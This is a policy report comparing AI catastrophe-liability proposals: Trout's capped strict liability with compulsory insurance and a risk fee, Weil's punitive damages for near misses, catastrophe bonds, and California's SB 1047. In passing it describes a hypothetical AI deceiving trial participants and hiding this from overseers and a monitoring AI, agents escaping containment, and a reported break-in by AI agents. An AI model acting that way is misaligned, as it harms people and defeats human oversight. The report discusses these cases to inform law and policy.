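# Cristian Trout's insurance proposal compared with other AI liability proposals

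## Trout's proposal: strict but capped liability backed by compulsory insurance

AI liability law determines who pays when an AI system injures people, damages property or loses somebody money. Most writing on it concerns ordinary accidents, but a smaller literature deals with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen or an AI agent shutting down a power grid. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) borrows a scheme from nuclear power to deal with these. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would have courts award extra damages instead. California's legislature passed a bill on the subject, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the European Union has its own liability rules. Trout has responded to Weil in print, but his two 2024 papers do not discuss SB 1047 or the European bills, so this report's comparison with those is not his.

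Under all of these schemes, a company may have too few assets to pay the damages a court could award, and so too little reason to avoid the harm. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. For example, if a $20 billion company's model did $200 billion of harm, a court could order the company to pay the full amount, but it would go bankrupt after paying a tenth, and its owners would lose no more than in a $20 billion disaster.

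Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a safety programme costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The programme would save the public $1 billion a year on average (half a percent of $200 billion). It would save the company only $100 million a year, because the company can never lose more than its own $20 billion, so the company would skip the programme.

Insurance can, in principle, correct this. An insurer covering the whole $200 billion could cut the premium (the yearly price of the policy) by about $1 billion once the programme was running, so the company would have good reason to spend the $300 million. This requires a policy large enough to influence the company's decisions and an insurer that can tell a careful company from a careless one. Most of the dispute over Trout's scheme is about whether either condition can be met. Insurance also creates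 *moral hazard*, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss. And a judgment-proof company has no reason to buy cover for damages it would never pay, so Trout wants the law to require companies to buy insurance.

### The nuclear model

In the early days of civilian nuclear power, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not sell it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to insure their *third-party liability*, the duty to pay people who were harmed but were not party to the deal, such as a power plant's neighbours rather than its customers. The act also sets a *liability cap*, a legal maximum on what operators must pay for one accident.

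Compensation comes from two layers of funding. The first is insurance that operators buy in advance from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool through which insurance companies share the risk. Since January 2024, federal rules have required $500 million of this insurance for each large plant site. Operators pay nothing into the second layer, which Congress added in 1975, until an accident at any plant costs more than the first layer covers. Every operator in the country then pays a share, currently up to about $158 million per reactor, or some $15 billion from roughly 95 reactors. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and the act leaves further relief to Congress.

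### The 2024 rule

Trout's version applies only to a *Critical AI Occurrence* (CAIO), his term for an event that causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. He suggests that a statute might define these events by the amount of money lost, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Because the definition includes near misses, an AI agent that gets into a power grid's control system and does $5 million of damage before engineers cut it off might count. The special rule would then govern the claim for $5 million. Trout does not say who would decide whether an event qualifies.

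Once an event counts, liability is *strict*, so victims must show that the model caused their loss but not that the developer was careless. The developer would keep a few defences, such as the claimant's failure to limit the damage. Under the usual alternative, *negligence*, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. In 2024, Trout argued for strict liability on the grounds that developers impose a large risk on people who impose nothing comparable in return, and that strict rules are more predictable and produce less litigation. His later work gives what seems a better reason. Under negligence, an insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping safety standards low, because courts tend to judge negligence against industry practice, or by paying lawyers to conceal evidence of carelessness. Strict liability makes both tactics much less useful.

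Liability is also *exclusive*, meaning that victims can sue the developer and nobody else in the supply chain, an arrangement insurance lawyers call channelling. Trout relies on economic research finding that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the businesses using their models, increasingly so as models act with less supervision. Exclusive liability also lets insurers commit their money to one policy instead of spreading it over every company in the chain. The drawback is that victims could not sue a hospital or bank that ignored the developer's warnings.

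Trout argues that developers would have more at stake under his proposal than they do now, even though it caps their liability. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, and he would set the legal cap well above that limit, with compulsory insurance for liability below the cap. Without a cap, he expects premiums to be prohibitive. He also doubts that a cap much above a figure like $200 billion would make companies more careful; he thinks they would reduce their activity instead. He offers no evidence for the number, which seems to be more an illustration than a recommendation.

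Under Trout's proposal, if an AI agent escaped during testing and took down a payments network, and the event met the definition of a CAIO, the businesses that lost money could sue the developer. They would have to prove their losses and that the agent caused them. The insurer would pay up to the policy's limit, and the developer would pay any remaining losses up to the cap. The victims could not claim losses above the cap from either.

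Trout gives four reasons for making the insurance compulsory:

- Developers are partly judgment-proof, so liability alone will not make them careful enough.
- The developer that wins the race is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. A premium turns a vague future cost into a bill due now.
- If everyone must buy, insurers do not end up with only the riskiest customers, and premiums stay lower.
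- Insurers will act as private regulators: they will inspect, model the risk, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

The proposal relies most on the fourth, and the evidence for it comes from the nuclear industry. ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premium based on what its inspectors find. Its ratings broadly agree with the federal regulator's reports. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a *mutual*, an insurer owned by the firms it insures, and sells policies only to members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the body through which operators police one another. INPO inspects and grades plants, and it once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by taking ignored warnings to the company's board and the regulator.

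That is impressive, but the timing weakens the argument. ANI was already insuring operators when the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979, and NEIL and INPO came afterwards. Trout later conceded that the sceptics "have a point" here, and concluded that mutuals do better than insurers owned by investors. Another problem, which he does not raise, is that NEIL mainly covers the owners' own losses, such as a wrecked plant or the cost of replacement power, which owners have good reason to worry about anyway. By his own account, moral hazard is usually worse when the victims are outsiders. So the nuclear record shows that a frightened industry can police itself under a regulator's supervision, but it is weaker support for compulsory third-party cover.

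### What the 2025 article changed

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) revisited the first of those four reasons and gave it less weight. He asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, which he takes to be the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster or withdraw. He writes that the result surprised him and is somewhat at odds with his earlier papers.

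The figures behind this date from the first half of 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, and both companies' finances were changing quickly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, has more recent evidence on what they can pay. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet. A company that can pay that much can cover damages in everyday lawsuits, but $20 billion is about thirteen times the size of that settlement.

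The $20 billion is the size of the policy, so we can't infer the size of the disaster from it. Measured against the $200 billion in the 2024 paper, the startups would almost certainly fail the test. Trout seems to accept this, since in a later essay, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he still lists judgment-proofness among the industry's problems, for "a large enough catastrophe".

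The 2025 article bases its case on failures other than judgment-proofness. Developers are racing for a market they believe is enormous, and preventing a rare disaster doesn't win them customers. A developer that funds safety research pays the full cost while its rivals share the benefit, so they all do too little of it. One company's accident could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Trout also thinks founders are selected for overconfidence. He asks the reader to imagine that OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. His gut feeling is that neither would act much differently, and he infers that judgment-proofness is not the only problem.

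It's a good thought experiment, but it cuts against him too. If $80 billion in the bank would not change how these companies behave, a premium of a few hundred million dollars probably won't either. What is left is the insurer's power to inspect, to set conditions and to refuse cover. So everything hangs on what kind of insurer the law produces, and Trout sketches a bad mandate and a good one:

| | Bad mandate | Good mandate |
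|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses using AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Which harms | Wide range, mostly small; insurers may exclude catastrophes | Named catastrophes that insurers may not exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Likely insurer | Several competing companies | One mutual, or one forced pool |

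A *captive* is an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. Trout argues that if the law accepted captives, the largest companies would insure themselves, nobody independent would examine their models, and smaller rivals would have to find cover alone. Under a badly designed mandate, insurers would also compete for the new market by charging low premiums, and would wait to learn about the risk from claims. Waiting for claims is tolerable when the risk is chatbot errors, but terrible when it is engineered pandemics.

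Trout prefers the insurer to be a mutual owned by the AI developers, because they would profit from fewer accidents and could pay for safety research together. If the developers will not form one, he thinks the government should threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover through a joint pool, at higher prices. A mutual might underprice its members' risk, since they are optimistic and racing each other. Trout would therefore require the insurer to hold a high rating for financial strength, which would make underpricing harder.

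Trout has an interest in AI insurance because he is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that writes safety standards, runs audits and builds risk models for AI insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with two of AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, makes the general case for such insurance. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the 2024 paper and, with the Centre for the Governance of AI, the 2025 article. Trout states that AIUC did not pay for the research and that he finished it before joining. The broad mandate he rejects looks like better business for a company such as AIUC, which counts in his favour.

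### Who would sell the policy

Trout asked insurers what they would charge. For policies that pay out at most a few hundred million dollars, some might charge 6 to 10% of that limit per year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. Ignoring the insurer's costs, a 10% premium would cover one full payout every ten years. He expects insurers to refuse limits much above $500 million. The good mandate starts at $2 billion, so it would need a mutual insurer or a compulsory pool from the first day.

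Insurers have not become more willing to cover AI since then. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. A few specialist insurers explicitly cover AI, with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They found that some policies cover certain losses by name, older policies may cover others without mentioning them, and the rest are excluded.

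Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect current worries about insuring AI to look exaggerated in hindsight, since cyber insurance also started tiny and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about ordinary AI losses, but the comparison is less reassuring for catastrophes, because a single $20 billion claim would exceed the size of the whole US cyber insurance business. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* gives the standard reasons why nobody sells catastrophe cover today: insurers have no stable record of past losses to price from, and one event could exceed any single insurer's capital.

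That leaves a gap between what insurers can cover and the cap. Commercial insurance might reach $20 billion for one company, but the cap Trout suggested in 2024 is $200 billion, and the minimum in his good mandate is only $2 billion. If the company in the earlier example had a $20 billion policy and $20 billion of its own behind that, halving the risk would save it at most $200 million a year, so it would still skip the $300 million safety programme. Trout would have government cover the losses that no insurer can and charge a fee for it. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson. Weil objects to having a cap at all.

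### Can insurers tell safe developers from unsafe ones?

Even if an insurer sells a large enough policy, the policy encourages safety only if the premium falls when a developer takes more care. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, think the premium won't fall, based on the record of cyber insurance. American officials hoped in 2012 that insurers would work out which security measures stop attacks and reward the companies that used them. Instead, Schwarcz and Wolff write, insurers sent out long questionnaires, could not check the answers properly, and mostly set prices by a company's revenue and industry. A firm that improved its security therefore paid about the same as before. If AI insurers set prices the same way, the developer in the example above that runs the safety programme will pay about the same premium as the one that doesn't.

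Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers often supply lawyers after a breach, and these lawyers may discourage anyone from recording what went wrong in case a plaintiff obtains the record. This reduces the insurer's costs but leaves everyone less able to prevent the next breach.

Trout agrees that lawyers are a problem and proposes strict liability and mandatory incident disclosure as remedies. He also has several replies to the objection about pricing. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections. Cyber insurers already do this with multi-factor authentication, and they have begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form. Testers can also attack an AI model cheaply, which isn't possible with a nuclear reactor. He argues that even a crude premium would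 rise with the scale of a company's operations, so it would at least slow the AI race.

This last reply concedes a lot, because a premium based on size penalizes growth without rewarding care. Size may also be the wrong measure of risky activity, since one of Trout's own examples of a catastrophe is a model that escapes during testing, before it has earned any revenue. However, the evidence from cyber insurance comes from a market where many insurers compete for many customers, and where thorough inspections cost too much and annoy clients. That market closely resembles the bad mandate Trout describes. A single insurer with half a dozen customers and billions at stake on each would have a strong reason to send engineers, as ANI does. Schwarcz and Wolff's argument therefore seems strong against AI insurance as the market would develop it, but much weaker against the single insurer Trout wants.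 Those engineers might not know what to look for, though, because there is still little agreement on how to make the insured models safe.

Trout also reviewed how insurers handled four kinds of disaster. His strongest example is nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers assumed one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate much more accurate. In cyber insurance, the NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Life insurers, who model epidemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well, but those covering business interruption took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Insurers did worst with terrorism, which they commonly covered for free before September 2001. After paying out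 $32.5 billion, they withdrew from the market, and the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have recognised it, even with poor data, but fail badly on dangers they never considered. He therefore wants a law that names the catastrophes and regular exercises to look for new ones. The pattern is real, but the line between recognised and unconsidered dangers is easier to draw in hindsight. Everyone had heard of pandemics in 2019, but the losses came in a way nobody was watching for. Cyber insurers' losses also jumped around 2020. Trout counts this as part of the pandemic, while Schwarcz and Wolff attribute it to a wave of ransomware, but on either account insurers failed to predict it. Even in nuclear power, where insurance has succeeded, it covers only a small part of the risk,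 since ANI's maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after inflation.

Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor and the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, raises a different objection. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), he accepts the usual premise for strict liability, that negligence will often be impossible to prove against an opaque AI system. But he argues that strict liability could leave people worse off even if accidents fell, because many victims already have health insurance. When a company's liability insurer pays for the same injury, the public has bought cover for it twice, the second time through higher prices, and strict liability makes this more common. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, replies in effect that health insurers do not charge more to people who use risky AI products,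 so health insurance creates no pressure for safer ones.

Geistfeld's argument is strongest for routine injuries, and therefore against the broad mandate that Trout already rejects. Catastrophes involve less double cover, because existing policies tend to exclude critical infrastructure failures and radiological harm, but they still involve some. If an AI system helped to start an epidemic, for example, the hospital bills would go to health insurers first.

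## Risks too large to insure: Weil's punitive damages and Trout's government fee

The worst AI disasters could cost far more than insurers can cover. Trout puts the most that insurers could cover for one company at about $20 billion. Weil put it at about $10 billion in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. By comparison, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, according to an estimate cited in Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). An *uninsurable risk* is a possible loss too large for the liable company and its insurers to pay. Weil and Trout both want developers to pay for running such a risk even if the disaster never happens. Weil would have courts collect the money after a smaller accident, while Trout would have the government collect it before training starts.

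### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

*Punitive damages* are money that a court awards on top of compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) would have courts use them differently, awarding them after a *near miss*, a harm small enough to compensate that shows a much larger one could have happened. The amount would depend on the size of the larger harm.

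Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. The people who deployed the system were lucky, in a sense, that its faults came to light in something as minor as a drug trial. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

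The general formula comes from Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N is the uninsurable harm that the developer should have expected, meaning its probability times its size. Here it is $2 billion.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, here $100,000.
- CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. If the injuries were certain to happen, it is $10 million.
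- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If halving the injury halves the risk, EP is 1. If halving the injury cuts the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

When EP equals EA, the formula gives $2 billion × ($100,000/$10 million), or $20 million. The formula's last fraction shifts money towards injuries whose prevention would also do the most to prevent a catastrophe. If the same system had also overcharged some patients by mistake, fixing its arithmetic would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so those patients would get little or no punitive damages. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that without this weighting, companies might learn to eliminate the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely.

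### What if the near miss was unlikely?

The clinical-trial figures are correct only if the near miss was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance of happening, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it creates. For the developer to pay the full $2 billion on average, the court would have to award $20 billion.

The formula produces that larger award if CT is *expected* harm. A 10% chance of $10 million in injuries makes CT $1 million, and each victim's share rises tenfold to $200 million. But Weil then says that finding CT only requires estimating how much compensable harm the system has actually done, which would return CT to $10 million and the award to $2 billion.

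The difference matters for more than the size of the award. If juries used the actual harm, a developer could halve its expected punitive bill by halving the chance of a near miss, even if it did nothing about the catastrophe. Weil explicitly wants to avoid this, so expected harm must be what he intends. The trouble is that the awards then become enormous:

| Chance of the near miss | Award needed to charge $2 billion on average | Punitive damages per victim | Ratio to compensation |
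|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 to 1 |
| 10% | $20 billion | $200 million | 2,000 to 1 |
| 1% | $200 billion | $2 billion | 20,000 to 1 |

An award of $20 billion equals Trout's limit for insurance and is twice Weil's, so a startup might not be able to pay it. At $200 billion, the developer is again judgment-proof, now for the near miss itself. Extinction risks reach that point even faster. Weil gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. The developer would owe that much even if the near miss had been certain.

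Weil told AXRP that his plan needs a high probability that each dangerous system causes a near miss before it causes a catastrophe, but doesn't need many near misses. The table shows that with $2 billion of uninsurable risk and a developer that can pay $20 billion, the developer isn't charged for part of the risk if that probability is under 10%.

### The legal obstacles

American law would probably block even the $2 billion award. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held unconstitutional a $145 million punitive award that Utah's highest court had approved on top of $1 million in compensation. The justices declined to set a fixed limit. But they said, in a remark quoted in an article from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation will satisfy due process,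 the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, his 100 victims would share $90 million instead of $2 billion.

Legal economists dislike this limit. Calandrillo (2012), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, calls the Court's presumptive ceiling of ten times actual damages arbitrary. Weil's proposal also requires abolishing the rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. He told AXRP that judges are unlikely to drop the rule, since they ignored better-known scholars who made a similar argument decades ago. He therefore puts more hope in state legislatures, which could abolish it by statute. Weil thinks a statute that gave companies advance warning might also satisfy the Supreme Court, which is partly concerned with fair notice. He may be right, but if the Court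 disagreed, no state could overrule it.

### Trout's fee

Trout's alternative, also from 2024, is a government scheme called the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers would have to pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover losses that no private insurer could. For a training run with the same 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $2 billion. The developer would owe it whether or not anything went wrong, so the chance of a near miss would no longer matter. Safety work that halved the risk would cut the fee by $1 billion, enough to justify the $300 million safety programme that the developer in the earlier example had no reason to buy.

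The word "insurance" is misleading for extinction, because there would be no government left to pay and nobody to receive the money. Trout accepts this, and says the fee would effectively be a *Pigouvian tax*, a tax equal to the harm that an activity imposes on other people. But the fee has the same problem as Weil's punitive damages. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would still cost $80 billion per training run, which amounts to a ban for nearly everyone.

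Charging a fee has some precedent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the Price-Anderson system has earned the US government a modest net profit. But no American nuclear accident has come close to using up the private layers, so we can learn little from the profit about whether the government charged the right price.

For AI, Trout would base the price on a survey of outside experts and developers. Developers know their own models best, but they also have the most to gain from a low estimate. To reward honesty, Trout would use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring method that asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn the most.

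Suppose ten experts are asked whether a training run has more than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. On average they predict that 20% will say yes, but 40% do. "Yes" is twice as common as predicted, so on a simple logarithmic scale each expert who said it gains a point. "No" is less common than predicted, at 60% rather than 80%, so each expert who said it loses about 0.4 points. The experts don't know this result when they answer, but people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately thinks the risk is high will therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, and so expect to score best by answering honestly.

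This is clever, but the reward for honesty would have to be worth more than a developer could save by giving a low estimate. If 100 people answered and the government averaged their estimates, a developer that reported zero instead of 0.2% would cut its own $2 billion fee by $20 million. The method also assumes that the other respondents answer honestly, and it can't help if all the experts are sincerely wrong.

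Trout would spend the fees on safety research through *quadratic financing*. Developers put their own money into the projects they find useful. To set each project's total funding, the government adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum, then makes up the difference from the fees. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which $12 million comes from the fees. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project gets only that $4 million. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, which individual companies tend to underfund. A developer could easily cheat by routing $1 million through each of four friendly companies, but officials could probably police this in an industry with so few members. Weil sees the same gap in research funding, and his January 2024 paper would put part of the punitive damages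 into an AI safety fund.

### The exchange between Trout and Weil

Trout made four objections to punitive damages: they are constitutionally novel, too few small accidents correlate with uninsurable risks, courts would estimate those risks erratically, and the awards would send developers a noisy signal. Weil has addressed most of these points in print, but in replies to other critics or in work that predates Trout's paper.

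In the AXRP interview, Weil concedes a good deal on the constitutional point. He also loses an advantage by falling back on legislation, because a plan that judges could adopt by themselves would have been much easier to start than a new federal fee.

He concedes the second point too, at least in principle. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) writes that his method fails for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots, his other term for near misses. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pressed him on very capable systems, which might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some would try to seize power and fail, and that others would have goals too narrow or short-term for them to bother hiding. He has had some evidence since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weil argues that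 the failures involved, weakened safeguards and breached containment, would also occur in the gravest scenarios. Near misses look less scarce than they did in 2024, but this one is stronger evidence about escaped agents than about, for example, a model that quietly helps someone make a pathogen.

Weil responds to the concern about erratic estimates by arguing that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of the danger, even if only implicitly, because nobody could otherwise say which precautions are worth taking. Juries would at least make their estimates after seeing how the system failed. This is a good reply, but Weil's own formula reduces the jury's advantage. He defines N as what a reasonable developer would have estimated at the time of training or deployment, and says that experts should not let a later accident change the probabilities. The accident can suggest which dangers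 to examine and reveal what the developer should have known, but it can't simply count as new evidence about the odds.

Trout's survey has the same difficulty and lacks that advantage, because the fee is due before the model exists. Expert opinion on AI risk varies widely. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites a survey in which the median expert gave AI a 5% chance of causing an extinction-level event, while a tenth of the experts said 25% or more. Those figures concern AI in general, and estimates for a single training run might vary even more. Trout himself describes predicting losses well enough to charge the right premium as "the critical challenge" in a recent call for researchers to help him design a federal backstop for disasters above about $10 billion.

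Weil told AXRP that jury awards can be noisy as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. That holds only if the company can pay even the largest awards. Suppose juries award $1 billion half the time and $39 billion the other half, for an average of $20 billion. A company that can pay at most $20 billion will pay either $1 billion or $20 billion, an average of only $10.5 billion. Bankruptcy limits what the company pays on high awards but not on low ones, so even unbiased juries deter too little. Trout's fee avoids this problem, and developers could also use it to see which risks to reduce for a lower bill.

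Weil, a former carbon-tax advocate, objects to taxing AI risk. He told AXRP that the comparison with a carbon tax fails because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, while two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in danger. A tax on size would therefore charge careful and careless developers the same. Trout's fee is meant to depend on the risk of the particular run, so this objection applies to it only if the survey can't tell careful developers from careless ones. Weil adds that if anyone could assess a system's risk that well beforehand, the government could just decide whether to allow it.

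In theory, the fee creates better incentives than punitive damages, particularly for startups and for disasters that give no warning. But someone has to price the risk of a model that nobody has seen yet, and it's hard to be confident that a survey can do that.

### The cap

Weil and Trout agree on much of the surrounding law, including strict liability and compulsory insurance. Weil would impose strict liability by classing the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category in which taking care is no defence. He would require more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, and would bar developers from deploying a model if they could not find affordable cover for it. Like Trout, Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. *Insuring Emerging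 Risks from AI*, an Oxford report by Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), combines strict liability for some AI harms, insurance mandates for some uses, and wider punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

Weil would let a developer insure itself if investors supplied enough capital, but Trout wants to bar captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure). Weil would also let victims sue several companies in the supply chain, while Trout would hold only the developer liable.

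Weil and Trout disagree most sharply about the cap on liability. Weil argues that a cap was acceptable under Price-Anderson because regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He therefore wants AI developers, directly or through insurers, to bear the *tail risk*, the small chance of an extreme loss. He thinks the nuclear model makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. Trout still expects liability above a high enough cap to add little safety.

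Trout seems right about startups. A company worth $20 billion has the same amount to lose from a $1 trillion disaster whether or not the law caps its liability at $200 billion. But for Alphabet or Microsoft, which were worth trillions when Trout wrote, the cap could spare shareholders large losses. Trout's fee would make companies pay in advance for losses above the cap, which makes the cap much easier to defend.

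Trout cites Weil's forthcoming paper *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*, but in his 2026 essay Weil already takes a softer position than he did in 2024. He says that even unlimited liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, and that insurance premiums won't reflect those risks either, because such a disaster would bankrupt the insurer too. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones. He keeps punitive damages for near misses, but also suggests public backstops and cost-sharing among developers, as in Price-Anderson's second layer. He doesn't mention charging developers for the backstop. Without a charge, a backstop would help victims but give developers no new reason to be careful. Trout warns that a badly designed backstop would "simply be a subsidy for AI companies".

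### Spreading the loss

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania when he published the idea, proposed a version of the shared arrangement. If one leading AI company caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from figures such as computing power, model size and revenue. Companies would have a reason to watch their rivals and share safety tools with them.

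The obvious worry is moral hazard, since a reckless company could leave its competitors to pay for the damage it causes. Friedman's simplest answer is that competitors would owe nothing until the responsible company had run out of money. That preserves the company's incentive to be careful, but only up to the point of bankruptcy, as is already the case today, so any improvement has to come from pressure by its competitors. His measure of riskiness also reflects a company's size more than its care, as crude premiums do. A large enough disaster could bankrupt several companies that had no part in it.

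In their AI Frontiers article on making extreme risk tradeable, Weil and Daniel Reti, co-founder of a startup that measures AI risk, proposed raising money from investors instead. An AI developer would issue a *catastrophe bond*, as insurers do for hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes towards the losses and the investors lose it. Because the money is set aside in advance, the bond can't become judgment-proof. The developer's payments would rise and fall with an independent safety index, which does not exist yet.

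Reti and Weil guess that investors in the bonds would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand a yearly return of 10 to 14%. If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The bonds would need a careful definition of the disaster that triggers a payout. Waiting for a court ruling takes years, but a quicker trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, might pay out for the wrong event. Investors would also tend to lose their money just as technology shares were falling. Even at $5 billion, the bonds would cover only half a percent of the $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's example.

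## California's SB 1047: a duty of care enforced by the state

SB 1047 was much closer to negligence than to strict liability. Under the final text, a developer would have been liable only if it had also broken one of the bill's rules, and the most important rules only required reasonable care. People often omit this condition and describe the bill as making AI developers liable for any catastrophe their models caused. The Los Angeles Times also omitted it in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), reporting that the state's attorney general could hold developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat.

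The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. No model was that large when Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in early 2024. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned (further trained) such a model on a large scale, at a cost above $10 million.

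Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if a human who did the same thing would be guilty of a crime such as one requiring intent or recklessness
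- other harms of similar severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. A developer would not be liable for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, tests for critical harm and conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer also had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess its dangers and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the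 model. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026.

A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider how good its protocol was, how faithfully staff had followed it, how rigorously the company had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of rivals with similar models. The comparison with rivals invites a problem Trout sees in negligence, where a whole industry can keep its standards low. The bill reduced this problem a little by making no factor conclusive.

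### Who could sue, and for how much

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules, and could ask for a court order, damages, punitive damages, legal costs and a civil penalty. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. Punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, as they generally do in California.

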